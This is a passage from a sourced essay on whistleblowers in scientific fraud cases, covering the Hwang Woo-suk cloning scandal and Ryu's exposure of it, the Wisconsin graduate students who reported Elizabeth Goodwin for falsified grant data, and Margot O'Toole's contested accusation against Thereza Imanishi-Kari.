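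In October and November, the programme interviewed Kim, who had by then moved to Pittsburgh, and got Hwang to agree to independent tests of his cells. According to Media.ba's *Investigative journalist revealed fraudulent cell claims of a national hero scientist*, Han had expected to find that Hwang had exaggerated, but found that the lines were ordinary stem cells from a fertility clinic.

MBC's first episode, broadcast on 22 November, covered the eggs rather than the fraud. Part of that story was already public. Gerald Schatten, Hwang's main American co-author, had broken with him ten days earlier over the egg donations, and the head of MizMedi had admitted on 21 November that the research used eggs from paid donors. On 24 November, Hwang admitted using eggs from members of his laboratory and resigned from his public posts, but denied having known at the time. The university's finding that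 he went to the hospital with a donor contradicts that denial.

The broadcast turned much of the public against MBC. The network received more than 500,000 angry emails, and advertisers left the programme. Hwang's supporters circulated a photograph of Han with his wife and small child, alongside a message calling for all three to be killed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*. Other Korean media then revealed that the programme had used hidden cameras and threatened former members of Hwang's team with prosecution if they did not cooperate. MBC apologised, suspended Han and another producer for a month without pay, and took *PD Notebook* off the air before it had broadcast the evidence of fabrication.

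### What Kim Seon-jong had done

Kim was one of the people Han had threatened. Han later admitted that threatening Kim violated professional ethics, and said he did it because Kim was one of the few people who could tell the truth. The threat gave Hwang's supporters a good reason to distrust anything Kim said.

Unlike Ryu, Kim had helped to make the false evidence. He confessed that, on Hwang's explicit instruction, he had turned pictures of two cell lines into pictures of eleven. He had also mixed stem cells from fertilised eggs at MizMedi with cells from Hwang's laboratory, so that cloned lines appeared to be growing. Park writes that Hwang had not specifically told Kim to do this. Hwang may therefore have believed that two of the lines were real when he ordered false pictures of the other nine.

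The University of Pittsburgh heard similar testimony when it investigated Schatten. Its *Summary Investigative Report on Allegations of Possible Scientific Misconduct* (2006) cites an unnamed former member of Hwang's group, who said that the pictures of lines 4 to 11 were really pictures of lines 2 and 3. (Line 1 was the one from 2004.) The witness also described receiving pairs of tubes for the DNA fingerprinting of lines 4 to 11. Each pair was supposed to hold a patient's cells and the matching stem cells, but according to the witness, both tubes came from the same source and other members of the group knew it.

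The same witness said that contamination ruined lines 4 to 7 on 9 January 2005 and that the laboratory threw them away the next day. It started six new lines between February and the end of March, but the team submitted its paper on 15 March, which in the witness's opinion left too little time. Schatten, who drafted the paper's text, had also heard about the contamination in January, but he accepted Hwang's explanation that it was a minor nuisance. Probably only a few of the 25 authors read the manuscript before submission.

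However, witnesses told the Pittsburgh investigators that lines 2 and 3 were genuine, and tests in Seoul later showed that they were not. If Kim had secretly switched the cells, his colleagues could have worked with those lines every day and still believed they were genuine.

### The scientists online

While *PD Notebook* was off the air, young Korean scientists began examining Hwang's published data. On 5 December, an anonymous writer on the website of the Biological Research Information Center (BRIC) pointed out that the 2005 paper contained duplicate photographs labelled as different cell lines. Heise online's *Korean Cloning Hero Deconstructed Online* describes another anonymous post, from 7 December, about the DNA fingerprints. For several lines, the stem cells' trace appeared identical to the patient's.

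Hwang needed to show a match, but these traces matched too closely. A DNA fingerprint is a line with peaks and small random wiggles between them. Two samples from the same person should have the same peaks but different wiggles. Witnesses in Pittsburgh said that in some of the published pairs the wiggles were also the same, so both traces must have come from a single sample.

The people who found these problems used the paper and its online supplement, which anyone could download, so they did not need access to the laboratory. Sei Chong and Dennis Normile, writing in *Science*, counted dozens of young scientists who worked on this without knowing one another. The journal's reviewers could probably have made the same comparisons, but they had no particular reason to suspect the pictures, whereas by December the dispute over Hwang had given many people a reason to check them.

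The posts showed that the published evidence was unreliable, but not whether the cells existed. Hwang said that his team had mixed up some photographs of real cells, and he told *Science* that the duplications were unintentional. On 16 December he admitted flaws in the data but insisted that he had true patient-matched stem cells.

By then Hwang was losing his allies. On 15 December, the head of MizMedi said that Hwang had fabricated data in the 2005 paper, and MBC broadcast its second programme that night.

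### The tests at Seoul National University

Seoul National University opened its investigation on 15 December too. Its committee had the cells and the laboratory's records, so it could find out whether there had ever been eleven lines. On 23 December it announced that there had been only two when Hwang submitted the paper. It found that contamination had reportedly destroyed four of the other nine, that nobody had confirmed before the submission that another three were stem cell lines, and that there were no records of the last two (The Scientist, *Hwang faked results, says panel*). Hwang resigned from the university that day.

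The committee still had to test the two surviving lines, which Hwang said would prove him right. On 29 December it announced that they did not match the patients' DNA. *Korean sleuths bring bad news for Hwang* (Cyranoski, 2005) reports that the lines' DNA matched embryos from ordinary fertility treatment. The committee also found no patient-matched cells among six lines that Hwang's team had made later.

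The final report, on 10 January 2006, covered the 2004 paper. The DNA of the paper's cell line did not match that of the woman Hwang claimed to have cloned it from, and the committee concluded that the line came from parthenogenesis. Hwang had suggested that someone had switched his cells, but the committee answered that a switch could not explain a parthenogenetic line or excuse the false DNA fingerprints. The committee did confirm that Hwang's team had cloned a dog.

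The committee's tests settled the matter, but probably no one would have ordered them without the earlier steps. Ryu's email led *PD Notebook* to investigate at a time when neither the journal nor the university saw a reason to. The programme's first broadcast and the posts on BRIC then made Hwang's results a public question.

Some authors still defend part of Hwang's work. In *Beyond truth and profit*, J. Park (2025; not the historian) accepts that there were fabrications but argues that later events supported Hwang's key achievements. He notes that the United States granted a patent on Hwang's techniques and that the chief editor of *Science* said the main discoveries remained valid. He also blames politics for drawing attention away from the real issues. This is a weak defence of the two papers, because a patent office does not repeat the experiments in an application and *Science* retracted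 both papers. Even if someone later succeeds with a similar method, that would not mean that Hwang's team had the cell lines it described.

### What it cost Ryu

The night before he wrote to MBC, Ryu predicted in his journal that he would lose his job, his patients and his income, and that his career would end. Most of this came true, at least for a time.

MBC hid Ryu's face and voice on screen and did not name him. But few people with inside knowledge of the cloning work had left, so he cannot have been hard to identify. Hwang learned who the informant was after the November broadcast, and his supporters put Ryu's name on their websites. Someone hacked Ryu's blog. Ryu and his wife received threats and spent about six months in hiding. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the whole family hid, but Lee of the Associated Press reports that the couple were separated from their child, who was less than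 a year old. Hwang also accused Ryu and other junior researchers of making the fake clones themselves.

The scientists who posted on BRIC avoided all this. They had used public data, so nothing in their posts identified them, and they stayed anonymous even after the university confirmed the fraud.

Ryu left his hospital in December 2005, and there are three accounts of why:

- Ryu told Kang in 2023 that he had taken a leave of absence and that the hospital forced him out when he asked to come back. His colleagues and professors had turned cold, and conservative professors thought it unacceptable to expose a former supervisor.
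- Choi Seung-ho, an executive producer at MBC, said in early 2006 that the informant's bosses could not stand the pressure and were about to throw him out, so he resigned.
- Hong Suk Il, the head of the hospital, said at about the same time that Ryu had to resign because he had stopped coming to work and could no longer meet the requirements of his training. He thought Ryu had left because of stress, since the press and the public kept telephoning him.

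These accounts are partly compatible, since someone in hiding could not come to work and Hong himself mentioned the calls, but they disagree about whether the hospital wanted Ryu gone. Choi and Hong each had an interest in their own version, and Ryu was speaking almost eighteen years later. Kang's article also mistakenly names *Nature* instead of *Science* at one point as the journal that published Hwang's papers. Even if Hong's account is right, the hospital does not seem to have made allowances for a doctor who was in danger because he had reported a fraud.

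Ryu, who had been training as a neurosurgeon, was out of work for two years, with a wife and a baby to support. In 2007 he found a post at another university hospital, where he started again as a pathology trainee, and he says the next four years were hard. He became a professor of pathology at Kangwon National University in 2013. By 2014 Hwang had lost his post and received a suspended 18-month prison sentence for embezzlement and breaking bioethics law, but he was working again, cloning animals.

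Ryu did not speak publicly for eight years, then told his story on a blog in December 2013. The following year, a feature film about the case, *Whistleblower*, became a hit in South Korea, and Hwang's supporters began to abuse him again. They called so often that he had the phone removed from his office. He complained that the film credited a reporter with many things that he and the online scientists had found out, according to *Korean Stem Cell Film Tops Box Office* in The Scientist.

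In *King of Clones*, a 2023 Netflix documentary, Hwang said that he had visited Ryu in March 2005, after the birth of Ryu's daughter, and had agreed to be her godfather, while Ryu was already in touch with MBC. Ryu, who was preparing to sue Hwang for defamation, replied that he first contacted the journalists in June and that his daughter was never baptised. The reports from early 2006 also date the email to June. But Ryu had probably spoken to the civic group about the eggs by March, so he may already have been working against Hwang when Hwang visited.

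Ryu told the Associated Press in 2014 that he did not regret reporting Hwang. When he spoke to Kang nine years later, he had recently asked the former MBC producer whether he could do it again and had not received a clear answer. Ryu said neither of them was sure.

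## Wisconsin, 2005: six graduate students report Elizabeth Goodwin

Elizabeth Goodwin was a geneticist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied how sex is determined in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In December 2005 her graduate students reported that she had put false data in a grant application. They were still working for her and knew which experiments they had done, whereas Ryu had left Hwang's laboratory before the work he came to suspect.

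Goodwin had come to Madison in 2000 and received tenure soon afterwards. Her department head, Michael Culbertson, called her the role model among the women he had recently hired. Her students liked her too. She threw a Christmas party for them every year, once took them all horse riding, and encouraged them when experiments failed. Jennifer Couzin interviewed five of the six students for *Science*'s *Truth and Consequences* (2006), the fullest account of what happened.

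### Three pages of a grant application

In October 2005 Chantal Ly, seven years into her doctorate, told Goodwin that her project was not working. She had tried for months to repeat the laboratory's earlier results, without success. Goodwin suggested that she switch to a gene that another student, Garett Padilla, was studying, and gave her three pages of a grant application that described the project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was reviewing that application at the time.

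Ly soon noticed that the application presented a figure as unpublished, although it had appeared in one of the laboratory's 2004 papers. She showed the pages to Padilla. He saw two images that looked identical to published ones but were labeled as different proteins. He also found the result of an experiment he had never done.

A reviewer at NIH could have spotted the reused figure by comparing the application with the 2004 paper. But a reviewer could not have learned from the application that an experiment had never taken place, and if asked for raw data, Goodwin could have sent an image from some other experiment. Even the other students might have assumed that Padilla had done the work, because it was his project. Only Padilla and Goodwin were in a position to know that he hadn't.

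Padilla could not have noticed this earlier because Goodwin showed no one her complete applications, as Culbertson later wrote in the newsletter of the RNA Society. The students therefore did not know what Goodwin was telling NIH, and the reviewers, who did, did not know what work the students had done. The reviewers may also not have looked very hard. On Wisconsin (2008), the university's alumni magazine, estimates that only a couple of the thirty or so scientists on an NIH panel examine a given application closely. Goodwin was caught because she handed part of the application to someone who worked in her laboratory.

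### Two confrontations and a log

Padilla sought advice from his fiancée's supervisor, a physiology professor, and from Scott Kuersten, a former postdoc of Goodwin's. Both told him to ask Goodwin for an explanation. Kuersten also urged him to keep a log of events, which Padilla later shared with *Science*.

He went to see Goodwin on 31 October. One of the disputed images was a Western blot, in which each protein shows up as a dark band. A band's appearance doesn't reveal which protein it is, so someone can change the result just by changing the label. According to the log, Goodwin denied having presented a published blot as new work, but became very nervous and repeatedly said, "I fucked up." Later that day she blamed a mix-up of computer files. Padilla felt she had resolved nothing.

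Two days later Padilla called a meeting of the other students and the laboratory's technician. They met in the engineering library so nobody would overhear them. Ly, who had recently had a baby, was not there. Padilla laid out the pages, and the students decided that he should talk to Goodwin again and try to get a clear account from her, or even persuade her to withdraw the application.

The second conversation, on 4 November, went much better. Goodwin asked for forgiveness and praised Padilla for pressing the matter. She said the application was unlikely to be funded anyway, and offered to tell her contact at NIH about some of the problems. She emailed the contact, copying Padilla, and he was ready to drop the matter. But NIH later approved the application, contrary to the prediction that had helped reassure him.

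Goodwin then told the students that the files had come to her without labels, and in January she said the figures were placeholders she had forgotten to replace because she had too many commitments. These explanations are partly compatible, since a busy person might well put the wrong file in a document, but they are less convincing for an experiment that nobody had done. The log gave the students a dated record of what she had said, so they did not have to rely on memory. It is still only Padilla's version of private conversations, and Goodwin declined to give *Science* hers.

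### The students' reasons, and the rule they agreed on

The students had several reasons not to go to the university:

- Ly was sure that reporting Goodwin would mean something bad for the laboratory, and at first she thought mainly about her own position. She had fled Cambodia with her family as a child, and her husband and mother had moved to Madison with her. She badly wanted the doctorate.
- Sarah LaMartina, who had spent six years on hers, could not see who would benefit. "Sure, it's the right thing to do, but right for who?" she asked. She also distrusted authority and believed that people who make mistakes deserve a second chance.
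- Mary Allen could not believe that Goodwin had falsified data, and at one point she refused to look at a second suspicious application.
- None of them knew what the university would do to Goodwin or to them.

Amy Hubert, the one student who did not speak to *Science*, later described the students' discussions to *On Wisconsin*. According to the magazine, reporting their supervisor would ruin their relationship with her if they were wrong and destroy years of their own research if they were right.

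They agreed to report Goodwin only if all of them wanted to, because they were worried about the senior students, who had the most to lose. The rule kept students with less at stake from deciding for Ly and LaMartina. Padilla, for example, had the strongest evidence, but he was only in his third year and was already thinking of leaving biology for law school. But the rule also would have let any student who still believed Goodwin block the report, and she had persuaded even Padilla for a while.

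The students took about seven weeks after the meeting in the library to all agree. During that time they went on chatting with Goodwin about their worms and their families, and LaMartina lost 15 pounds. They discussed the problem almost only with each other. Allen had decided to change laboratories, which would have solved her own problem, but she worried that Goodwin would do the same thing to other students later. In the end, all six were uncomfortable with Goodwin's denials and thought she might falsify data again.

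### The report, and a test of Goodwin's explanation

On 21 December 2005, Ly and Padilla took the pages to Culbertson. They arrived with notebooks and copies of papers, and he assumed they wanted to discuss experiments. He wrote for the RNA Society that he did not want to believe them but could see that the evidence suggested fraud. Goodwin came to his office the next day because one of the students had told her about the meeting. On 6 January, Culbertson let her explain herself to the whole laboratory while he listened from the back of the room, and she said there that the figures were placeholders.

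Some of the students wanted to accept this, but others proposed a test. If one application contained false figures because Goodwin had been too busy when she wrote it, an application from another period should contain none. The students asked Culbertson for complete copies of two applications. He thought this was a good experiment, but he could not hand over confidential applications without her consent. An associate dean pointed out that anybody could request them under federal or state open-records law, and one student did so within a day. The university blacked out the names and salaries but left the science, and the students found more signs of fraud in both applications.

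This was a fairer test than confronting Goodwin a third time, because she could have passed it. A clean second application would have made her explanation more believable, though it could not have explained Padilla's missing experiment. The test also required the students' knowledge of their own work, and someone else with the same documents might have understood much less from them.

Two professors, including associate dean Irwin Goldman, held a short inquiry and recommended a full investigation. Goodwin resigned at the end of February 2006, as the investigation was beginning.

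### What the investigators found

The university's committee reported on 26 April that it had found "evidence of deliberate falsification" in three applications, one to the US Department of Agriculture and two to NIH. The university had already cancelled the grants, which were worth 1.8 million dollars according to *Science*. Black's *Geneticist investigated for misconduct* lists federal awards to Goodwin with the same total, including an NIH grant of 1.4 million dollars for 2002 to 2006. If the university used those sums, a large part of the money was awarded before she wrote the renewal application that Ly saw. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Panel says former UW professor falsified data*, the chancellor wrote that he would have had grounds to start dismissal proceedings if Goodwin had stayed.

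Goodwin maintained her innocence. Her lawyer, Dean Strang, said the university's investigation was only an informal screening and that nobody had ruled on the charges at a hearing, because she had resigned. That may be a fair complaint about procedure, but in 2010 Goodwin pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the government. She admitted putting false data in a progress report to convince federal reviewers that her laboratory had achieved more than it had. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Former UW-Madison researcher guilty of misconduct* calls this a rare criminal prosecution for research misconduct.

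The plea concerned one false statement, but ORI, the federal office that oversees such cases, made broader findings the same year. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Scientific Misconduct* (2010) lists false data in two NIH applications and concludes that she acted knowingly and intentionally. As part of the plea agreement, she accepted a three-year exclusion from federal grants and contracts.

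An outsider could have found some of the false data by comparing images. Goodwin had reused figures from her own papers with new labels, and had altered one to disguise its source. For other items, ORI needed to know what the students had seen. One student had bred worms with a mutation in a gene called *star-2* and counted the abnormal ones. Goodwin's table greatly overstated the numbers and included kinds of abnormality the student had never seen. She had also cropped a student's photographs of where one gene was active and claimed they showed the activity of a different gene.

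One application used the same two columns of bands in two figures, flipped horizontally in one of them. A reader could tell from this that at least one figure was false, but not which one. A witness testified that the laboratory had observed only one of the two results.

### The three papers

The committee also questioned figures in three published papers, in *Molecular Cell*, *Developmental Biology* and *Nature Structural & Molecular Biology*. It could not find the data for several of the figures. Grens's *Questioned findings confirmed* reports that William Mellon, the associate dean responsible for research policy, said this did not mean the figures were false.

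The doubt about the *Developmental Biology* paper concerned two panels of one of its nine figures, according to a letter from co-author Philip Iannaccone quoted in Nanopolitan's *The Goodwin case* (2007). Iannaccone's group found original data for the figure and repeated the experiments with new materials. The results supported the paper, and the authors published a correction in April 2007. The *Molecular Cell* paper's authors and editor concluded that it needed no correction. A scientist who had not worked on the third paper said his laboratory had confirmed its main conclusion, and the paper's editor saw no sign that the findings were wrong. ORI's 2010 findings concerned only the grant applications.

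The replications support the papers' conclusions, but they don't show that the original figures were honest. When data are missing, an investigator often can't tell whether somebody lost them or never had them. Padilla's evidence about the grant application was stronger than missing data, because he could say that the experiment had never been done.

### What became of the six students

When the students met their thesis committees in spring 2006, only Hubert received permission to continue with her original project. By September 2006, three of the six had left without a doctorate, after a combined 16 years of work.

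- **Chantal Ly**, in her seventh year, learned that her work in the laboratory had come to nothing. She became a technician in a cancer laboratory as a stopgap and planned to leave science.
- **Sarah LaMartina**, in her sixth year, spent two months in another laboratory on a project she had recently started under Goodwin, but it failed. She moved to Texas as a technician at the company where Kuersten worked.
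- **Garett Padilla**, in his third year, went to law school in Minnesota.
- **Mary Allen**, in her fourth year, started again at the University of Colorado in Boulder. She expected to need eight or nine years in all to finish graduate school, and put off having children until then.
- **Jacqueline Baca**, also in her fourth year, started a new project in another Wisconsin laboratory. She could not say how much time she would lose.
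- **Amy Hubert** moved to the laboratory of Philip Anderson, another worm geneticist in the department, and was close to finishing in 2008.

Reporting Goodwin was not the only cause of all this. The committees told Ly, LaMartina and Baca that much of their work was unusable, and the students did not think fraud was necessarily the reason. They blamed Goodwin's relentless optimism, which had kept them working on doubtful results. The university's investigators were harsher, writing that she seemed to have pressed students to hide results she did not want and to read too much into weak data. Ly's project was failing before she saw the application. When she could not repeat the laboratory's earlier results, she had assumed she was making a mistake.

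Hubert's case helps separate the two kinds of loss. Most genes produce a protein, but Goodwin believed that *laf-1*, a gene that affects the worms' sex, produced a small piece of RNA instead. This would have been a major discovery. Hubert came to doubt it and spent long days mapping the gene by older methods, which placed it somewhere other than where her colleagues were looking. In September 2006, seven months after Goodwin resigned, Hubert identified the gene. Anderson told On Wisconsin that the small RNA was a "phantom" and that the students chasing it would never have got results.

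Hubert had helped report Goodwin and lost the same supervisor, but she could continue because her work was sound. This suggests that the other students had already lost most of those years before anyone spoke to Culbertson. But Hubert is only one case, and she was also well advanced and found another worm laboratory in the same department. If nobody had reported Goodwin, some of the others might still have earned doctorates with theses based on weak results.

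Because the students reported Goodwin, the laboratory closed, their funding stopped for a time, and they all had to find new supervisors within months. Allen moved to another state partly by choice, since she was determined to leave Wisconsin. Padilla might have gone to law school anyway, though he said the experience made up his mind. The students' research had progressed slowly, so hardly any of them had published with Goodwin, and they had few papers that people could now distrust.

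### Why a careful procedure did not protect them

The university followed its rules and in some ways did more than they required. At their first meeting in January, Goldman promised the students that their salaries would continue. After the university cancelled the grants, the laboratory had no money for two weeks, until he found some from the two colleges where Goodwin had held her post. He answered the students' questions throughout, including whether they should talk to a reporter, and helped them look for new places. Anderson's group invited them to its weekly meetings.

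They were isolated anyway, largely because of the confidentiality rules. Hubert said that the investigators asked them not to speak about Goodwin to anyone, while Goodwin remained free to defend herself, and that they had the impression she was criticizing them around the department. Culbertson could not tell his own professors what was going on. Many of them knew about the investigation, and some had heard who had started it, but they had not seen the evidence. One student asked a professor whether the students had done the right thing, and he said he didn't know. Ly heard a rumour that Goodwin had had to fake something because her students could not produce enough data. The students even learned of her resignation from a biologist in the laboratory next door.

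Confidentiality exists partly to protect an accused person who may be innocent, so the university could not have published the evidence in January. But confidentiality also prevented it from correcting the rumours, and the students had to work among people who knew and liked Goodwin. Culbertson later gave the committee's report to his whole department, but Padilla said that nobody came to apologise.

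Culbertson concluded in his essay for the RNA Society that "perfect procedures only minimize harm to innocent parties". Kay Fields, an investigator at ORI, told *Science* that becoming a whistleblower is never a good career move, although her office estimates that graduate students and postdocs bring between a third and a half of the cases in basic research. Goodwin had found a job in the private sector by July 2006. United Press International's *Fingering fraud takes toll on students* (2006) reports that, according to her lawyer, the job gave her "fewer headaches" and she was much happier.

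Goldman then wrote a policy for the College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, which adopted it in 2007. It commits the college to using its "best effort" to find funding for students and research associates who risk losing theirs by reporting misconduct in good faith. He knew of no other policy like it in the country. The policy covers salaries, which the university had mostly protected in this case, but it can't give students back the several years they spent on failed experiments. Mellon expected that extending it to the whole university would require a special fund, because a cancelled grant leaves no money to pay the students.

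Allen finished her doctorate in Colorado, became a postdoc in Boulder in 2010, and later became associate director of a research institute's local branch, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Mary Ann Allen*. Her CV lists her as principal investigator on an NIH grant of almost $1.9 million. She also runs her university's training in responsible research. On the University of Colorado Boulder's *responsible conduct research* page, she says that she was once a student in a lab whose head committed misconduct, and that she wants to teach students and postdocs how to survive such "ethical swamps".

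## Boston, 1986 to 1996: Margot O'Toole and an accusation that was not upheld

In May 1986 Margot O'Toole, a postdoc at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), questioned a paper that the head of her laboratory had just published. Unlike Ryu, she had pages from a laboratory notebook to support her doubts. Three groups of scientists examined her concerns over the next three years, and none found fraud. ORI found fraud in 1994, but an appeals board overturned that finding in 1996.

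The immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari headed the laboratory. Her best-known co-author was David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who ran the other laboratory behind the paper. People call the affair the Baltimore case, although nobody formally charged him, according to the London Review of Books' *The Baltimore Case*. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) sets out the evidence charge by charge.

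### What the paper reported

Mice make many different antibodies, which are proteins that recognise foreign substances. The two laboratories took an antibody gene from a white strain of mouse and put it into a black strain. They then used two markers to study the antibodies the altered mice produced. The idiotype, a feature of the part of an antibody that recognises its target, showed whether the antibody resembled the one from the inserted gene. The allotype, a small inherited difference between the strains, showed which strain's gene had produced it.

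In *Cell* on 25 April 1986, David Weaver, Imanishi-Kari, Baltimore and three colleagues reported the surprising finding that many antibodies had the idiotype of the inserted gene but seemed to come from the mouse's own genes. According to The New York Review of Books, they emphasised "idiotypic mimicry" as the explanation, meaning that the inserted gene had somehow caused the black mice to make imitations of the white mouse's antibody.

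The main table gave results for hybridomas, which are antibody-producing cells fused with tumour cells so that they keep growing. In the altered mice, 28% of the hybridomas from the spleen and 68% of those from the lymph nodes had the idiotype, 172 in all. In normal mice, 1 in 244 did. Only 42 of the 172 had the white strain's allotype, so the paper attributed most of the rest to the black mouse's own genes.

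### BET-1 and the seventeen pages

The laboratory detected the white strain's allotype with a reagent called BET-1, which was supposed to attach to antibodies with that allotype but not to the black strain's. The laboratory made BET-1 in batches and labelled each batch with radioactive iodine, so its quality varied.

O'Toole arrived in June 1985 on a one-year appointment to extend the paper's findings. According to Salon's *The Baltimore Case* (1998), she tried for several months to duplicate the experiments and could not. She later testified that BET-1 never worked for her and that she had often complained about it. Imanishi-Kari and Moema Reis, who did much of the laboratory's antibody testing, denied hearing such complaints.

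The board doubted O'Toole's account, partly because she had read a draft of the paper that overstated how well BET-1 worked and had apparently not objected. One of her own tests, from January 1986, also showed the reagent working very well. But her experiments needed more precision than those in the paper, because she had to tell a small amount of one allotype from a large amount of the other. She may well have had trouble with a reagent that her colleagues found good enough.

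Reis left the laboratory in January 1986, and O'Toole used one of her notebooks for breeding and testing mice. In May, she saw pages in it that seemed inconsistent with the paper and copied 17 of them. In one test, BET-1 had reacted with the wrong protein 93% as strongly as with the right one. In another, a supposedly normal mouse had about as many idiotype-positive hybridomas as the altered mice, which would have ruined the paper's central comparison. The pages also held the raw counts for the altered mice in the main table.

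Both strange results had innocent explanations. Reis said the samples in the BET-1 test were contaminated and that she had run it only to get an idea. A molecular test later showed that the supposedly normal mouse was an altered one that the laboratory had misidentified, and even ORI apparently accepted this. The evidence about the mouse was in a different notebook, so O'Toole had good reason to ask about the result but could not have settled the matter from Reis's pages.

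### The reviews at Tufts and MIT

O'Toole took the pages to Brigitte Huber, a pathology professor at Tufts University who was friendly with both women. According to ORI's later brief, O'Toole did not think it was fraud at that point and "wanted to keep it among friends". Huber brought in two other immunologists, Henry Wortis and Robert Woodland. Huber and Wortis met Imanishi-Kari twice, looked at data and decided she had answered the concerns.

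O'Toole disagreed and went to MIT, where Herman Eisen asked her to put her concerns in writing. He then met with her, Imanishi-Kari, Baltimore and Weaver. Eisen thought she had raised real questions about whether the data justified the conclusions, but he considered this an ordinary scientific dispute that further work and debate would normally resolve.

These reviewers understood the experiments, but they were not very independent. Wortis had supplied BET-1 to the laboratory and read the paper in draft, and Imanishi-Kari moved to Tufts that July. The board found no basis for thinking that any of them had lied to protect her. That is a reasonable conclusion, but honest reviewers may still accept a friend's explanation too easily, and O'Toole had grounds for wanting someone else to check the work.

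The dispute might have ended there if the authors had published a correction, but they did not publish one at that stage. According to Salon, the historian Daniel Kevles hints in his book on the case that a correction might have satisfied O'Toole.

### NIH finds errors

NIH opened its own investigation and appointed three scientists to help. They read the notebooks of Reis, O'Toole, Weaver and Imanishi-Kari. In January 1989, NIH announced that it had found errors serious enough to need correction but no evidence of fraud.

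The paper overstated how selective BET-1 was. Its main table also described the results as coming from individual hybridomas, but the laboratory had tested the fluid in wells that could each contain several. For example, if ten wells each held two hybridomas and five of the wells had one positive hybridoma each, half the wells would test positive, but only a quarter of the hybridomas would be positive. ORI later calculated that the table's figures should have been about 20% and 50%, not 28% and 68%.

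Baltimore testified that he had known about the wells before publication and had "let it slip by". Several experts told the board that the lower figures did not affect the paper's main point. The board also found the same loose use of "hybridoma" and "clone" across the laboratory's notebooks, including O'Toole's. This made an honest mistake more plausible, but the mistake was still in the paper's most important table. The authors clarified it in two published letters of correction, the second of which NIH required.

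### Congress, the Secret Service and ORI

A House subcommittee under John Dingell also held hearings on the paper in 1988, 1989 and 1990. O'Toole testified at the first, as did Charles Maplethorpe, a former graduate student who said he had seen falsified data in the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reports that the subcommittee did not invite the accused to that hearing.

After Congress subpoenaed the data in June 1988, Imanishi-Kari handed over her records. The subcommittee asked the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeit money, to examine the notebooks. Its examiners compared inks, paper, the marks that writing leaves on the sheet below, and the printed tapes from gamma counters, which measured radioactivity in the samples. They concluded that Imanishi-Kari had not produced some pages and tapes when their dates suggested.

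NIH reopened its investigation in May 1989. Federal prosecutors in Maryland declined to bring charges. In October 1994 ORI issued a 231-page report finding that Imanishi-Kari had deliberately fabricated and falsified data. It proposed barring her from federal grants and contracts for ten years. O'Toole had now persuaded a federal agency. Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate, testified for ORI, as did Joseph Davie, one of the three scientists who had investigated for NIH and found no fraud. But Ursula Storb, another of the three, thought Imanishi-Kari had no scientific reason to falsify the BET-1 data.

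### Why the appeals board rejected the dating evidence

Two members of the appeals board and an outside virologist heard the case over six weeks from June 1995. They had more than 70 original notebooks, and they considered the evidence afresh instead of reviewing ORI's reasoning. ORI had to show that deliberate fabrication or falsification was more likely than not. ORI conceded that the disputed data, if real, were enough to support the paper, so the case depended mostly on whether one of Imanishi-Kari's notebooks was authentic.

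The Secret Service examiners had assumed that Imanishi-Kari wrote up the notebook as she did the experiments. Several people who had worked with her testified that she did not, and O'Toole and Maplethorpe, who testified for ORI, did not contradict them. Imanishi-Kari kept loose tapes in folders and around her office, and Baltimore remembered some of them turning yellow on the window sill. She pasted them onto pages months later, often with estimated dates, and put the pages into a binder in 1988 on a lawyer's advice. The board reasoned that the measurements on a page dated 1984 could be from that year even if she had written the page in 1986.

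The examiners also thought it suspicious that some of her 1985 tapes were greenish, because other researchers' notebooks had no green tapes dated after January 1984. But MIT no longer had many of the notebooks, because students and postdocs usually took theirs when they left. Other researchers, including O'Toole, often copied the numbers without keeping the tapes. The building manager had also swapped broken printers without recording it, so the examiners could not be sure which printer had produced a tape.

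In one case both sides agreed that a date was probably wrong. Two tapes, on pages dated 20 and 21 March 1985, had register numbers 01447 and 02799. An examiner had seen no other notebook in which the counter advanced that far in a day, and Imanishi-Kari accepted that the tapes were probably not from consecutive days. ORI argued that she had invented a series of tests in March to discredit the bad BET-1 result that O'Toole had copied. But that result was from May, so false dates in March would not have helped her. She also usually cut the register numbers off her tapes, and a forger would have had strong reason to remove these. The board concluded that the dates were probably wrong but that ORI had not shown she meant to deceive.

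### Why the statistics did not prove fabrication

ORI's statistician, James Mosimann, argued that some of the handwritten counts did not look like the output of a machine. If a counter repeatedly measures one steady radioactive source, the readings follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. With an average of 400, about two-thirds of the readings fall between 380 and 420. Mosimann assumed that low counts from many wells would follow a mixture of up to nine Poisson distributions, and the disputed counts did not fit that pattern.

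The board found no good evidence that counts from different wells should behave like this. The limit of nine came from his computer, not from biology. The result also depended on how he grouped the numbers. Terry Speed, the statistician who testified for Imanishi-Kari, showed that grouping the counts in thirties instead of tens made one disputed dataset fit the model.

Mosimann also found that the digits 1, 3, 7 and 8 appeared too often. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits, but Imanishi-Kari had copied the counts by hand and rounded them inconsistently, which could also make some digits more common. Earlier studies had used final digits that carried no information, whereas Mosimann's method included digits that did, such as the 7 in 27,000. ORI's other statistician testified that he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone. The Stapel case had both strange numbers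 and a confession, but Imanishi-Kari denied everything and nobody claimed to have watched her invent data.

The board gave considerable weight to motive. If BET-1 reacted with the wrong antibodies, the authors would have counted some of the mouse's own antibodies as products of the inserted gene. That would have made their main finding look weaker, so they had little reason to hide the problem. O'Toole agreed that trouble with BET-1 would not much undermine the paper. Imanishi-Kari had also shown O'Toole a draft and let her use a notebook with much of the problematic data, which someone hiding a fraud would be unlikely to do.

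Another of the board's arguments is less convincing. Gilbert had testified that people who fake experiments usually make the data too neat, and the board pointed out that many of the disputed pages were messy and did not help the paper. But ORI believed that Imanishi-Kari had invented some of the data to make other results look genuine, and a careful forger might include some mess for that purpose.

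O'Toole's most direct evidence of fabrication was a remark she attributed to Imanishi-Kari. At a meeting in May 1986, Imanishi-Kari showed the reviewers pages of data, one of which looked "brand spanking new" to O'Toole. O'Toole testified that Imanishi-Kari said she resented having to spend time "generating" the data. The board thought it more likely that she resented having to find or organise them, since a forger would be unlikely to complain to her accuser about the work. That reading is plausible, but the board was interpreting a remark made nine years earlier.

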